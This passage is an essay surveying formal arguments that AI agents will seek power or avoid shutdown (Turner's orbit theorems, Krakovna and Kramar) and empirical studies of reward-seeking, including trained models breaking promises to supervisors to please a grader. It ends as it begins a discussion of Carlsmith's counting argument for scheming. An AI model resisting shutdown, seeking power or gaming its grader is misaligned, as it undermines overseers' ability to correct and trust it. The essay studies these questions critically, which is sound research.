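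The suggestion that death by the red ghost is actually "5 googolplex" states is therefore a claim about the encoding, and it is false for Pac-Man. Turner accepts that if reward functions could distinguish between that many ways of being dead, most of them would favour dying at once. The same reasoning would lead him to accept the orbit claim about Dreamland for any agent whose encoding distinguished Dreamland's states, and to reject it where Dreamland exists only in our diagram.

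One commenter objected that this moves the subjective choice into the design of the interface. An encoding of Pac-Man with only three states (the start, death, and living happily ever after) would remove the tendency to survive. Turner answered that no single encoding has to be correct, and that a prediction should combine how the world works with our beliefs about which agents people will build and which reward functions are likely for each design.

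This is a good answer to the objection that anyone can define the states as they please, but the encoding determines only which distinctions a goal could make. It doesn't provide a measure over goals, which would represent beliefs about which reward functions are likely. For example, a program that receives a million different screens might have a goal that depends only on the score displayed in one corner, and then most of the permutations that the encoding allows would be irrelevant to that goal.

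## Turning an orbit count into a probability

Suppose somebody has proved that most goals in every orbit favour survival, and we want to know how likely a particular agent is to avoid shutdown. The agent has one goal from one of these orbits, and we can't tell from the proof which goal it is.

With the utilities 10, 5 and 0, let w be the total probability we give to the two arrangements that favour death, so the probability of survival is 1 − w. We can set w anywhere from 0 to 1 without changing the four-to-two count. The same is true of any orbit with at least one member on each side. The theorem is therefore consistent with any probability that the agent will survive, including 0 and 1.

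The missing quantity is how probable the members on each side are, on average:

P(B)/P(A) = (number favouring B / number favouring A) × (average probability of those favouring B / average probability of those favouring A)

An orbit theorem sets a lower limit on the first factor but doesn't limit the second. In the Pac-Man choice the first factor is 2, so death is more likely than survival if the arrangements that favour death are, on average, more than twice as probable as the others. For the pixel-flipping agent with goals about observation histories, the first factor is at least 4⁴⁹, or 2⁹⁸, so the average probabilities would have to differ by more than that factor to reverse the result. Enough evidence can overturn a majority of any size, though a larger majority takes more.

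On his website, turntrout, Turner compares the situation to Minesweeper, where clicking on a hidden mine loses the game. Suppose that for every tile on the board, either that tile or its mirror image hides a mine. Then for any method of choosing a tile, either that method or its mirror image hits a mine at least half the time. A player who knows a safe tile can still click on it every time. Turner also draws a wheel of fortune with twelve reward functions, ten of them in flames, to represent someone who knows only the orbit of an agent's goal, but he adds that specifying a reward doesn't work like this.

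### Weighting goals by simplicity

One popular way to weight goals favors those that short programs can compute. We fix a general-purpose computer (a universal Turing machine) and give each program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight. A reward function's weight is the total weight of all the programs that compute it. This simplicity prior would give little weight to reward functions that make power-seeking optimal if all of them were very contorted, but Turner proves a limit on how strongly the prior can favor other reward functions over them.

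1. Take an environment that meets the conditions of proposition 6.9 or theorem 6.13, and let φ be the permutation that the theorem uses. It gives each reward function that strictly favours the non-power-seeking action its own partner that strictly favours seeking power.
2. Take a program that computes one of these non-power-seeking functions, R. If we add instructions that permute the states before looking up the reward, the longer program computes φR. Let c be the number of bits this adds.
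3. Each program for R therefore has a partner for φR with 2^−c times its weight.
4. Adding up over all the non-power-seeking functions gives P(power-seeking) ≥ 2^−c × P(non-power-seeking).

If c is 20, the factor is 1 in 1,048,576. Leaving ties aside, a prior could put 99.9999% of its weight on goals that don't favour power and still satisfy the theorem.

Turner thinks the true figure is much higher. The proof counts only the power-seeking functions that come from permuting some other function, although many power-seeking functions may have short programs of their own. It also uses only one permutation when many would work, and ignores how many more options power provides. He adds that if the bound were nearly tight, permuting the whole prior by φ would make power-seeking almost certain. He doesn't expect a proof that power-seeking goals are at least as probable as the rest, because some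 choices of universal machine could give the non-power-seeking ones especially short programs.

Adding permutations can't raise this method's lower bound above the probability of the non-power-seeking goals. Singling out one of 1,024 permutations takes ten bits, which divides its contribution by 1,024, so the smaller weights cancel the larger number of permutations. The limit holds for any number of permutations because the rule that keeps the prior's total weight from exceeding 1 also applies to their descriptions. Under equal weights, by contrast, n suitable permutations give a ratio of n to 1 between power-seeking and non-power-seeking goals. Power-seeking functions with short programs of their own could still make up most of the prior, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

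The constant c also depends on the environment. Turner first claimed that one constant would work for every environment, because a short program can find φ by trying every permutation. He later corrected this in the online discussion. The search program needs a description of the environment as input, and that description counts towards c, so the bound gets weaker as environments get more complex.

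In the same discussion, a commenter tried to use the bound to compare power-seeking goals with the goals developers want. Suppose the simplest reward function is 20 bits shorter than the simplest one developers would want, and describing a permutation takes 15 bits. Some power-seeking function would then be at least 5 bits shorter than the simplest wanted one, which gives it at least 32 times the weight. Turner found the conclusion plausible but pointed out that the simplest function is probably constant, and permuting a constant function changes nothing. The argument would have to start from the simplest function that strictly favours some action, and nobody has estimated how much shorter that function is than the simplest wanted one.

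Turner described the theorem as reasonable formal evidence that the simplicity prior has "malign incentives". In 2024 he added that he no longer endorses the post because its speculation seems wrong, though he still calls its technical explanations correct. The theorem rules out a prior that gives power-seeking goals zero weight, but a weight of one part in a million would not amount to a tendency to seek power.

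### The agent's own values

Thorstad argues that facts about an agent's permuted values are "motivationally inert", meaning that they tell us little or nothing about how the agent will behave. His example uses the star-shaped environment with eight states. The agent values shutdown at 3, each of the two places in the left room at 2, each of the two in the right room at 1, and the hub and both entry states at 0. It therefore shuts itself down. He then swaps the value of shutdown with that of one other state:

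| Values | Shutdown | Left room | Right room | Best choice for a patient agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | Shut down |
| After a swap with the right room | 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 3 | Go right |
| After a swap with the left room | 2 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | Go left |

The full orbit has 1,680 members. For a patient agent, entering one of the rooms is strictly best in 1,210 of them, shutdown is strictly best in 321, and the two tie in 149. Although the ratio against shutdown is almost four to one, this agent is certain to shut down because it acts on its own values, not permutations of them.

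Thorstad thinks the most natural way to make the count matter is to argue that the agent was lucky to get the values it has. On this argument, slightly different design or training could easily have given it one of the permuted value functions, so if we train many such agents, many will avoid shutdown. He replies that the theorems don't model training or how agents learn values, which makes the claim hard to assess. As in his robbery example, he also doubts that a capable learner could easily have had the permuted values. If the other outcomes involve grievous harm to humanity, he thinks a superintelligent agent could reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better, even if its moral learning and training data were far from perfect.

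This is a good reply to the argument from luck, but we still need probabilities when we don't know which of the 1,680 value functions an agent has. That is true even if its training made the actual one inevitable. Thorstad's view of moral learning is in effect a view about what those probabilities should be. He supports it partly with the robbery example and partly with evidence from language models. He told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. That shows that the model could recognise the right answer, but not that it would act on it.

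Turner and colleagues claim less than the argument from luck does, since they offer the count as a guide only without prior information, which designers usually have. We can work out how much information it would take to overturn the count in Thorstad's example. Suppose the designers want an agent that accepts shutdown, and their efforts make each of the 321 functions that strictly favour it k times as probable as each of the others:

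| k | Probability that the agent strictly prefers shutdown |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 100 | 96% |

A little over four is enough to make shutdown more likely than not. The main disagreement is about whether designers can achieve that. Turner and colleagues think it may be hard to specify goals without bad incentives, while Thorstad thinks capable learners will mostly end up with decent goals. Thorstad concludes that we need assumptions about an agent's capacity to learn and its training before we can turn facts about most value functions into predictions. The same conclusion follows from the formula for the odds, without any premise about moral learning.

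### The no-free-lunch theorems

Researchers who study search algorithms have already worked through a version of this problem. A search algorithm looks for a good input to an unknown function by trying inputs one at a time, without repeating any. In the original no-free-lunch theorem, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all such algorithms perform equally well on average when every function from one finite set to another is given equal weight. This holds for any performance measure that depends only on the values the algorithm finds.

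Schumacher, Vose and Whitley extended the No Free Lunch theorem in 2001 to sets of functions that are closed under permutation, as Alabert, Berti and colleagues (2015) recount. The sharpened theorem holds for a set if and only if the set is closed under permutation. Showing that a set isn't closed is therefore enough to show that the theorem fails for it, and Igel and Toussaint (2003) used this to find such cases in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*.

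For example, suppose three boxes contain 10, 5 and 0, and an algorithm opens them until it finds the 10. Over all six arrangements, it opens two boxes on average, whatever order it uses. Under the ghost-heavy weights from the earlier table, with the ghost's utility in the first box, that box holds the 10 with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.2. An algorithm that starts with the first box then opens 1.6 boxes on average, and one that leaves it until last opens 2.4.

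Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, showed that the no-free-lunch theorem holds if and only if all the functions within each orbit have the same probability, though that probability may differ between orbits. These are the exchangeable distributions, under which every orbit claim about single goals also carries over to probabilities. For both the no-free-lunch and power-seeking results, equal probability within each orbit is an assumption about the world, separate from the permutation argument.

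Igel and Toussaint also proved that closed sets are a negligible fraction of all sets. With three outcomes and three possible utilities (10, 5 and 0), there are 27 utility functions in 10 orbits. These functions form 134,217,727 non-empty sets, of which only 1,023 are closed, or about 1 in 131,000. This fraction is limited evidence because it gives every set equal weight. Someone who doubts that counting goals equally is informative should have the same doubt about counting sets of goals equally.

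There are better reasons to expect closure to fail. Igel and Toussaint argue that the functions in important real-world problems are unlikely to form closed sets. In many of these problems, similar inputs have similar values, and most permutations destroy that pattern. Closure can also fail because the functions are simple, since a short program can compute a regular function but not most of the irregular ones in its orbit. Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result…*, showed that the theorem fails for functions whose description length is sufficiently bounded.

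*Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) reports that, because closure is rare, many researchers have concluded that these theorems matter little in practice. It points out that algorithms that revisit inputs also break the theorem's conditions. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) cites a proof by Maurice Clerc that the theorem fails for certain classes of continuous functions and for certain sets that aren't closed.

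If the theorem fails, we can conclude that some algorithm does better than another by some measure, but not which one or by how much. Similarly, if the goals in an orbit have unequal probabilities, agents may be more or less likely to seek power than the count suggests, so someone who rejects equal weights still has to find out what the weights are.

### Two ways to draw a goal at random

Two philosophers have asked what we could predict about an agent if its goals really were random. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), makes assumptions about the desirability of each way the world might turn out. Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), makes assumptions about the utility function as a whole. Neither set of assumptions implies the other:

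| | Gallow | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|
| Different outcomes | Independent, with the same average desirability | Interchangeable, so no permutation changes the distribution |
| Further conditions | Each outcome's distribution is symmetric about the average | Every region of possible utilities has some probability, and total indifference has none |
| Not required | That all outcomes have equally wide distributions | That outcomes are independent |

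Gallow shows that for any two acts in a one-off decision, each is as likely as the other to be better. The difference between their expected utilities is a sum of independent terms, each symmetric about zero, so it is as likely to be positive as negative. This is true no matter how many people one act would kill or how much power it would bring.

When there are three or more acts, they need not be equally likely to be the best. Gallow usually lets the agent care about which act it performs as well as what results, so different acts never lead to the same outcome. If the desirability of every outcome also has the same bell-shaped distribution, with standard deviation σ, the expected utility of an act has standard deviation σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + …), where the p's are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. This equals σ for an act with a guaranteed outcome, 0.71σ for a fair coin toss and 0.58σ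 for a fair three-way lottery. The act with the largest standard deviation is the most likely to be the best, and also the most likely to be the worst. Random agents are therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance, though the bias can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, the agent chooses the three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. Even without the bell-shaped distribution, no act's probability can fall below 25% when there are three acts, or below 12.5% when there are four.

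Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose a different prize is available on each of ten days, and on the first day an agent can take that day's prize or wait. If all the prizes have the same distribution of desirability, the first is the favourite with probability 1/10, so the agent waits with probability 9/10. This is consistent with the even odds between two acts, because waiting gives access to the best of the nine remaining prizes.

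However, more choices do not always mean a better chance of survival. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Other things being equal, a random agent that decides on a complete plan at the start is much more likely to play, because most of the available plans start with playing. The third bias he finds is towards an agent keeping its present desires. He finds no bias towards acquiring resources or improving its own abilities.

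Tarsney compares the lotteries over outcomes that an agent can obtain after each of two choices. In the weakest case, one choice makes available every lottery the other does and more, and a random agent is more likely to make that choice. In a stronger case, one choice lets the agent improve on the other's lotteries in every direction. Suppose an agent can either accept a fair three-way lottery or pick one outcome to receive probability ½, leaving ¼ for each of the others. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the first option has an expected utility of 5 and the second 6.25. Every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes prefers the second option, so a random agent chooses it with probability 1 regardless of the weights within the orbit.

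Tarsney then allows the outcomes to be relabelled, as orbit claims do. If one choice offers a permuted copy of another's lotteries, a random agent should be at least as likely to make the first choice, and strictly more likely if that choice also allows improvements on the copy in every direction. These two results need a correction, because the proof assumes that a set of lotteries and its permuted copy are equally likely to contain the better lottery, which is true of swaps but not of rotations. The earlier pair of Pac-Man lotteries is a counterexample, since a rotation connects them but the left one is better in four of the six arrangements of 10, 9 and 0. A distribution concentrated near that orbit can satisfy all of Tarsney's conditions and still give the left lottery a probability close to ⅔ of being better. Requiring the permutation to be an involution, as Turner and colleagues do,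 repairs the proof.

Tarsney assumes less about how utilities are spread out, which leaves many choices unranked. When Pac-Man chooses between the ghost and a fair coin toss over the two fruits, Gallow's assumptions make each option equally likely to be the better one. Tarsney's allow the probability that the ghost is better to be anything between ⅓ and ⅔, depending on whether the three utilities tend to look like 10, 1, 0 or like 10, 9, 0.

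Tarsney proves that no definition of power can avoid this, using two menus that are symmetric across outcomes. With three outcomes, the first menu lets the agent rule out any one outcome and give the other two probability 1/2 each. The second lets it give any one outcome probability 3/5 and the other two 1/5 each.

| Utilities, in any order | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
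| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers to raise the chance of the good one. The first menu is better for every member of the first orbit, and the second menu is better for every member of the second orbit, so which menu is more likely to be preferred depends on how we weight the orbits. If we draw the utilities uniformly from 0 to 1, ruling out an outcome is better with probability ⅔, but a different distribution could change that figure.

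Tarsney thinks the results are most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive under almost any utility function, unless the alternative is already very good or pursuing power has serious downsides. The results may have little predictive value in a world where many agents hold each other in check and seeking power is very risky.

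Neither Gallow nor Tarsney argues that the goals of real AI systems are random draws. Gallow grants the assumption for the sake of argument and calls for empirical work on what future systems will want, if anything. Tarsney leaves open that future agents will predictably have values that disincline them to seek power, but adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

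## Applying the count to a training process

A trained model gets its goal through training, not by a random draw. Developers specify a reward function, a learning algorithm uses it to adjust a network, and the network may come to pursue a goal. That goal would then guide what the network does in situations that never came up in training. A count over goals can be applied at several of these steps, and it compares different things at each.

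| Step | What we can permute | What the orbit count compares |
|---|---|---|
| Developers specify a reward function | The rewards of states, observations or features | Reward functions they might have written |
| Training turns the reward function into a network | The same rewards, with the algorithm, starting network and environment fixed | Training runs that differ only in the reward |
| The network acquires a goal | The values this goal gives to states that training never reached | Goals that fit the same behaviour in training |
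| The network acts in a new situation | Nothing further | – |

The 2021 theorems assume that the agent acts optimally for its reward function, so they leave out the training process. Turner and Tadepalli try to include it. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines the goals that training does not rule out.

### Leaving the first room

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari adventure game in which the player dodges traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. It is known to be hard for AI agents because rewards are rare. Turner and Tadepalli use it to ask whether a training process is retargetable. The parameter θ is now the reward function used in training, and f(A | θ) is the probability that the resulting network ends up in A. Retargetability is therefore a property of the training process, and power-seeking is a property of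 the network it produces.

Their question is whether the player leaves the first room. The player acts for 1,000 steps, and only the final screen counts. Call the screens that the player can reach only by leaving O_leave, and all the other reachable screens O_stay. If every screen has its own reward, a perfect planner heads for the screen with the highest one. In every orbit, the reward functions that make it leave then outnumber those that make it stay by at least n to 1, where

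n = |O_leave| / |O_stay|, rounded down

If 2,500 screens required leaving and 1,000 did not, n would be 2, because the proof needs whole copies of the smaller set. The exact ratio with no tied rewards would be 2.5 to 1. Turner and Tadepalli argue, without counting the screens, that O_leave must be vastly larger, since a player who leaves can see more rooms and reach more combinations of score and inventory.

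This planner can search every course of action 1,000 steps deep, which no real learning algorithm does. For learned behaviour, Turner and Tadepalli switch to a simpler reward, a weighted sum of the items the player holds at the end, and consider DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015. DQN explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so rewards elsewhere never affect what it learns. The network stays in the room whatever weights we give the four items. Rearranging the weights therefore can't make it leave, so DQN is not retargetable out of the room. The orbit tendency is instead toward staying, because every member of every orbit leads to staying.

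A better explorer might reach the three rooms to the right, one of which has a sword. Suppose all the weights are positive and different. Turner and Tadepalli reason that if the trained player stays in the first room with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two weights would then make the player leave the room to get the sword.

The paper's own list of possible inventories, though, includes finishing with both items. When the weights are positive, both items together are worth more than the key alone, so a learner that collected as much reward as possible would always leave, and there would be no exceptions for the swap to apply to. The swap matters only for a learner that sometimes settles for one item. The signs of the weights also matter, as they did in StarCraft II. If all four are negative, the best outcome is to finish with nothing, which the player can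 do without leaving.

Turner and Tadepalli prove the general theorem, the ratio for the perfect planner, and a 4-to-1 ratio for one simple learner, which tries the five opening moves, records their rewards and then repeats the best. This learner can try all five moves equally easily, so moving a reward from one move to another changes its behaviour to match. A learner in the full game has no such symmetry. If we reward only the starting state, almost any algorithm will learn to stay put, but most of the algorithms available in 2022 would learn nothing useful if we moved that reward to finishing the game.

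The rest is informal or speculative. Turner and Tadepalli say that Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores routes back to places it has found, "probably" explores well enough to be highly retargetable. They speculate that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable, since an algorithm is useful partly because it can train an agent for many different tasks. They also speculate that different reward functions would instil different internal goals, just as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities. If all this holds, advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function.

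Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that if a procedure approaches a limiting rule as it runs, and the orbit claim holds for that rule, then under mild conditions the claim also holds for the procedure after some finite time. This would make the step from ideal to real algorithms easier. The noisy Pac-Man choice shows why the conditions matter, since no single level of noise was small enough for every list of utilities. The conjecture therefore needs some limit on how close rewards can be, or on how many goals we consider.

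### Permuting what training never tested

Krakovna and Kramar start from the concern that trained agents don't get their goals by chance, since training shapes those goals to reflect what developers want. So they ask which goals remain possible after training, and apply the orbit argument only to those.

"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" assumes that the agent learns a goal that can be written as a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin, which in training is always at the end of the level. Its behaviour there fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin in tests, the agent ignored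 it and ran to the end.

Now put the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down and the others let it carry on. Training never visited this state or the shutdown state, and the agent can't get from here back to any state it saw in training. The argument has four steps:

1. Take a goal in the training-compatible set that makes shutdown optimal.
2. Pick a state that the agent can reach from here and keep returning to. The expected number of visits, with later visits discounted by γ, must be greater than 1.
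3. Swap that state's reward with the reward for shutdown. The agent can collect the larger reward more than once by staying active, so shutdown is no longer optimal.
4. The swap affects only states that training never visited, so the new goal still fits the agent's behaviour in training.

Different swaps put the large reward in different places, so they produce different goals. If n states meet the condition in step 2, the goals that avoid shutdown outnumber those that accept it by at least n to 1 in every orbit within the set. Krakovna and Kramar express this as a share of n/(n+1), which is 90% for nine such states. A higher γ makes n larger, because a state where the agent can remain counts if it is at most 22 steps away when γ = 0.9 and at most 459 steps away when γ = 0.99.

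This setting favours the result because shutdown gives its reward only once, whereas a terminal state in the earlier theorems kept giving its reward forever. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can go directly to any of three other states and stay there, which makes each of their rewards worth ten times as much as if it were received once. The table shows the outcome for every way of assigning four rewards to shutdown and these three states.

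| Rewards | Arrangements where shutdown is best | Arrangements where carrying on is best |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 100, 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 18 |
| −1, −2, −3, −4 | 24 | 0 |

The guaranteed ratio of 3 to 1 is exact only for lists like 100, 3, 2, 1, where one reward is much larger than the others. If we draw the rewards uniformly from 0 to 1, shutdown has a 1 in 4,000 chance of being best. The chance would be 1 in 4 if shutdown kept giving its reward.

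The last row is the top row with 5 subtracted from every reward, which breaks Krakovna and Kramar's stated assumption that rewards are never negative. In the earlier theorems, this subtraction would change nothing because every course of action lasts for ever. Here it reverses the result completely, because an agent that expects only losses does best to stop early. Whether a learned goal assigns ordinary existence a small positive or negative reward is an empirical question that permutations can't settle.

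Step 4 also needs a condition that the paper's list of assumptions omits. The paper assumes that the agent can't get from the new situation back to the training states, but the proof also requires that the agent can't reach, during training, any unvisited state whose reward the swap changes. For example, a robot might be trained in a hall with a door that it never opens, and its behaviour might fit a goal under which the room behind the door is worth little. A swap that moves a large reward into that room would make opening the door optimal during training. Because the robot didn't open it, the new goal is outside the training-compatible set. CoinRun levels are separate, so the condition holds there.

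Even with these conditions, the result is an orbit claim about a restricted set of goals. To say that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks the agent's goal uniformly from that set, which reintroduces a measure over goals. The uniform draw also requires rewards to lie within a fixed range.

A weaker assumption is enough, namely that the learned goal's values for the unvisited states are exchangeable, given what training fixed. Even this is a strong claim about how networks generalise, because it implies that what an agent learned in training gives no hint about which unfamiliar states it will value more than others. The CoinRun example suggests that training does give some hint. Most goals that fit the training behaviour give haphazard values to the new levels, but the agent that Krakovna and Kramar describe pursued the end of the level, one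 of the two regular goals they name.

### Turner's objection and Krakovna's reply

Turner made much the same point in the online discussion of the paper, using an experiment in which a network controls a mouse in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. A training-compatible goal could assign any values in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, such as a reward only for the bottom-left square. Very few such goals would send the mouse towards the cheese or the top right, so a goal drawn uniformly at random would almost never produce what the network did. Before seeing the results, Turner had predicted that the mouse would sometimes pursue the cheese and sometimes go to the top right, because both had coincided with reward in training.

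He also objected to calling reward a goal, which he argued encourages people to assume that the network will adopt it. In the usual algorithms for training language models, reward determines how strongly each sampled action changes the network. He suggested the name "reinforcement function" instead.

Krakovna accepted that learning a goal from the training-compatible set was a strong assumption, and said that the paper concerned standard reinforcement learning and made no claim about language models. She also agreed that the set doesn't predict how a network will generalise. But she argued that it can still predict power-seeking, because many different motivations, including the kind Turner had described, would make it useful to stay active.

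Another participant pointed out that the argument requires only that the network behave as if it were maximising a reward function, not that it store one. Krakovna agreed and offered to reword the paper's description of goals. Turner replied that he was assessing the claim as written, and that one can nearly always find some reward function that fits behaviour after the fact. He eventually granted that power-seeking would follow from the paper's assumptions, but he didn't think they were likely to hold.

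Krakovna's defence is reasonable but limited. A forecast that an agent will avoid shutdown is much coarser than a forecast of its path through a maze, so it could hold under many unequal weightings of the goals. But the figure of n/(n+1) comes from the same uniform draw that gave such poor forecasts in the maze. Without that draw, we are left with only the informal idea that staying active helps with most things, which people already had before the theorems.

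### Turner's change of view

Turner had been moving away from his own results for some time. In a 2022 essay, which Turner and Tadepalli cite in their first footnote, he argued that reward shapes a network but need not become its goal. In the 2023 exchange with Krakovna, he wrote that he regretted spending thousands of hours on the power-seeking work and sometimes imagined retracting one or both papers.

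In 2024 he published an essay criticising arguments that infer scheming from the number of possible schemers. A footnote describes him as "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cites his two papers on power-seeking as evidence. He objects to the inference from "more networks have this property" to "training will probably produce it", and points out that the same reasoning would predict neural networks always overfit. He isn't claiming the theorems are false, and he says explicitly that he isn't arguing that alignment will be easy. He still worries about people who deliberately build agents and set them large tasks.

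The same essay says that nobody had used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward. Later experiments make this claim hard to defend.

### Reward-seeking during a training run

During training, an automated grader scores a model's output. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what they intend behaves the same as one that does what the grader rewards. Both goals are training-compatible, so we can distinguish them only when they conflict. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believe.

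The researchers took models from two stages of an o3 training run at OpenAI that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each model and trained each copy on thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the opposite. The documents described only what each authority preferred, never how AI models behave, so that the copies couldn't imitate an example. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

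| Stage of the run | Broke the promise: grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise: grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, models from later stages of the run also tended to side with the grader on trivial style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the gap changed comparatively little. Training a separate open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

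The effect may depend on the training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning.

These results are evidence about the weights within an orbit. Training on o3 shifted probability towards one kind of goal, satisfying the grader, which would be a tiny part of any orbit of rewards over states. The results don't show whether goals that favour power outnumber the rest, because the test offered one way to keep the promise and one way to break it, so neither side could outnumber the other.

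The late model resembles the agents in the theorems in one respect. If we swap what it believes the grader and the leadership want, its behaviour usually changes to match, so its beliefs work as a parameter that can retarget it. An agent that pursued whatever its grader rewarded would seek power under most rearrangements of the grader's rewards, if the environment had the right symmetry. But developers decide what graders reward, and they do not choose a rearrangement at random.

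### Which traits spread

If training supplies the weights, a theory of training might predict them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking reasoning dominate, however rare it is at first. When the starting probability of this reasoning and the variety of training are plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where it dominates from those where it doesn't.

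Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact formula for a single step. Let s be 1 if a response shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which the step multiplies that response's probability. The change in how common the trait is equals

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is the covariance of ω and s, and it is positive when training favours responses that show the trait. It is one term of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. A second term covers traits that researchers measure inside the network, where the score of the same response can change. Suppose a model gives four responses with probability ¼ each, and two of them flatter the user. If a training step multiplies the probabilities of the flattering responses by 1.4 and 1.0, and those of the others by 1.0 and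 0.6, the covariance is 0.1 and flattery rises from 50% to 60%, which can happen even if the reward has nothing to do with flattery.

The formula also has a limit similar to DQN's in the first room. Training changes the probabilities of responses the model already gives. If no response shows a trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't spread, even if it would correlate strongly with reward. A permutation of rewards can therefore move the best reward to behaviour the learner never tries, and the learner's goal may not change to match.

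To test the formula, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90% across conditions, and added a condition with no hints. Within each of three matched seeds, every condition used the same 1,600 underlying problems. They then used 512 fixed questions to measure how far a wrong hint pulled the model towards a wrong answer. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint, and the formula closely tracked the change.

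All of these runs used the same reward rule, so a count over reward functions can't distinguish between them. But some produced a model that works out the answer and others produced a model that does what the user suggests, depending on what correlated with reward in the data. This is direct evidence that weights depend on more than the reward function, though it concerns a single habit in a very small model and has no bearing on power.

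*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) extends the point to agents that learn several tasks in turn. Brown and Young trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features are a main influence on how the agents generalise. If some features attract an agent more than others, its values for unfamiliar states are not exchangeable, and the uniform draw in Krakovna and Kramar gives the wrong weights. The probability of avoiding shutdown could then be higher or lower than n/(n+1), depending on which features are salient.

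Chance also affects the result of training. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small model choose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. Sixty runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with one wording of the request for a rating in half the runs and another wording in the rest. The resulting models had very different personalities. One called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and others praised their own drafts as perfect. Zhong calls it mostly a toy project, but it supports treating the result of training as a probability distribution, as Turner and Tadepalli do. It gives no reason to think that the distribution is uniform.

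### Swapping the reward itself

None of these comparisons permutes the training reward while holding everything else fixed, as a test of retargetability would require. Højmark and colleagues come closest. To check their method, they trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b to please different authorities: the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership. They then put the authorities in conflict in synthetic documents. On short programming tasks, each copy consistently sided with the authority it had learned to please. Changing the target of training changed the goal the model acted on, as retargetability requires. But the researchers built these copies to have known goals, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary change of reward would change a model's goal as cleanly.

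Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, trained models in more realistic scenarios, rewarding them for beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains that the training hadn't covered, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This supports the speculation that the choice of reward affects what a model comes to value. It also counts against treating values in new situations as a random rearrangement, because the rewarded traits carried over to situations outside the training.

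Researchers could test the orbit claim directly in a small environment with one outcome on the left and two on the right. They would train a network for each of the six arrangements of the same three rewards, repeating each with many matched seeds. The claim would be true of that training process in that environment if at least as many arrangements made the networks usually go right as made them usually go left, and if this held for other lists of rewards. The result would also show how far exploration and the starting network move the count from the 4 to 2 expected for an optimal agent. The test would cover only the training step, not which arrangement developers choose.

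## Trying to build an orbit count for scheming

The most prominent argument that training will produce schemers also counts goals, but it keeps the training reward fixed and counts the goals that would lead a model to earn that reward. Carlsmith (2023) examines the argument at length in *Scheming AIs* and concludes that a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers is some version of it.

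### Carlsmith's counting argument

Suppose developers reward a model for each gold coin it collects during an episode, the stretch of activity that a single reward covers. Carlsmith lists four kinds of model that would score well:

| Kind of model | What it wants | Why it collects coins |
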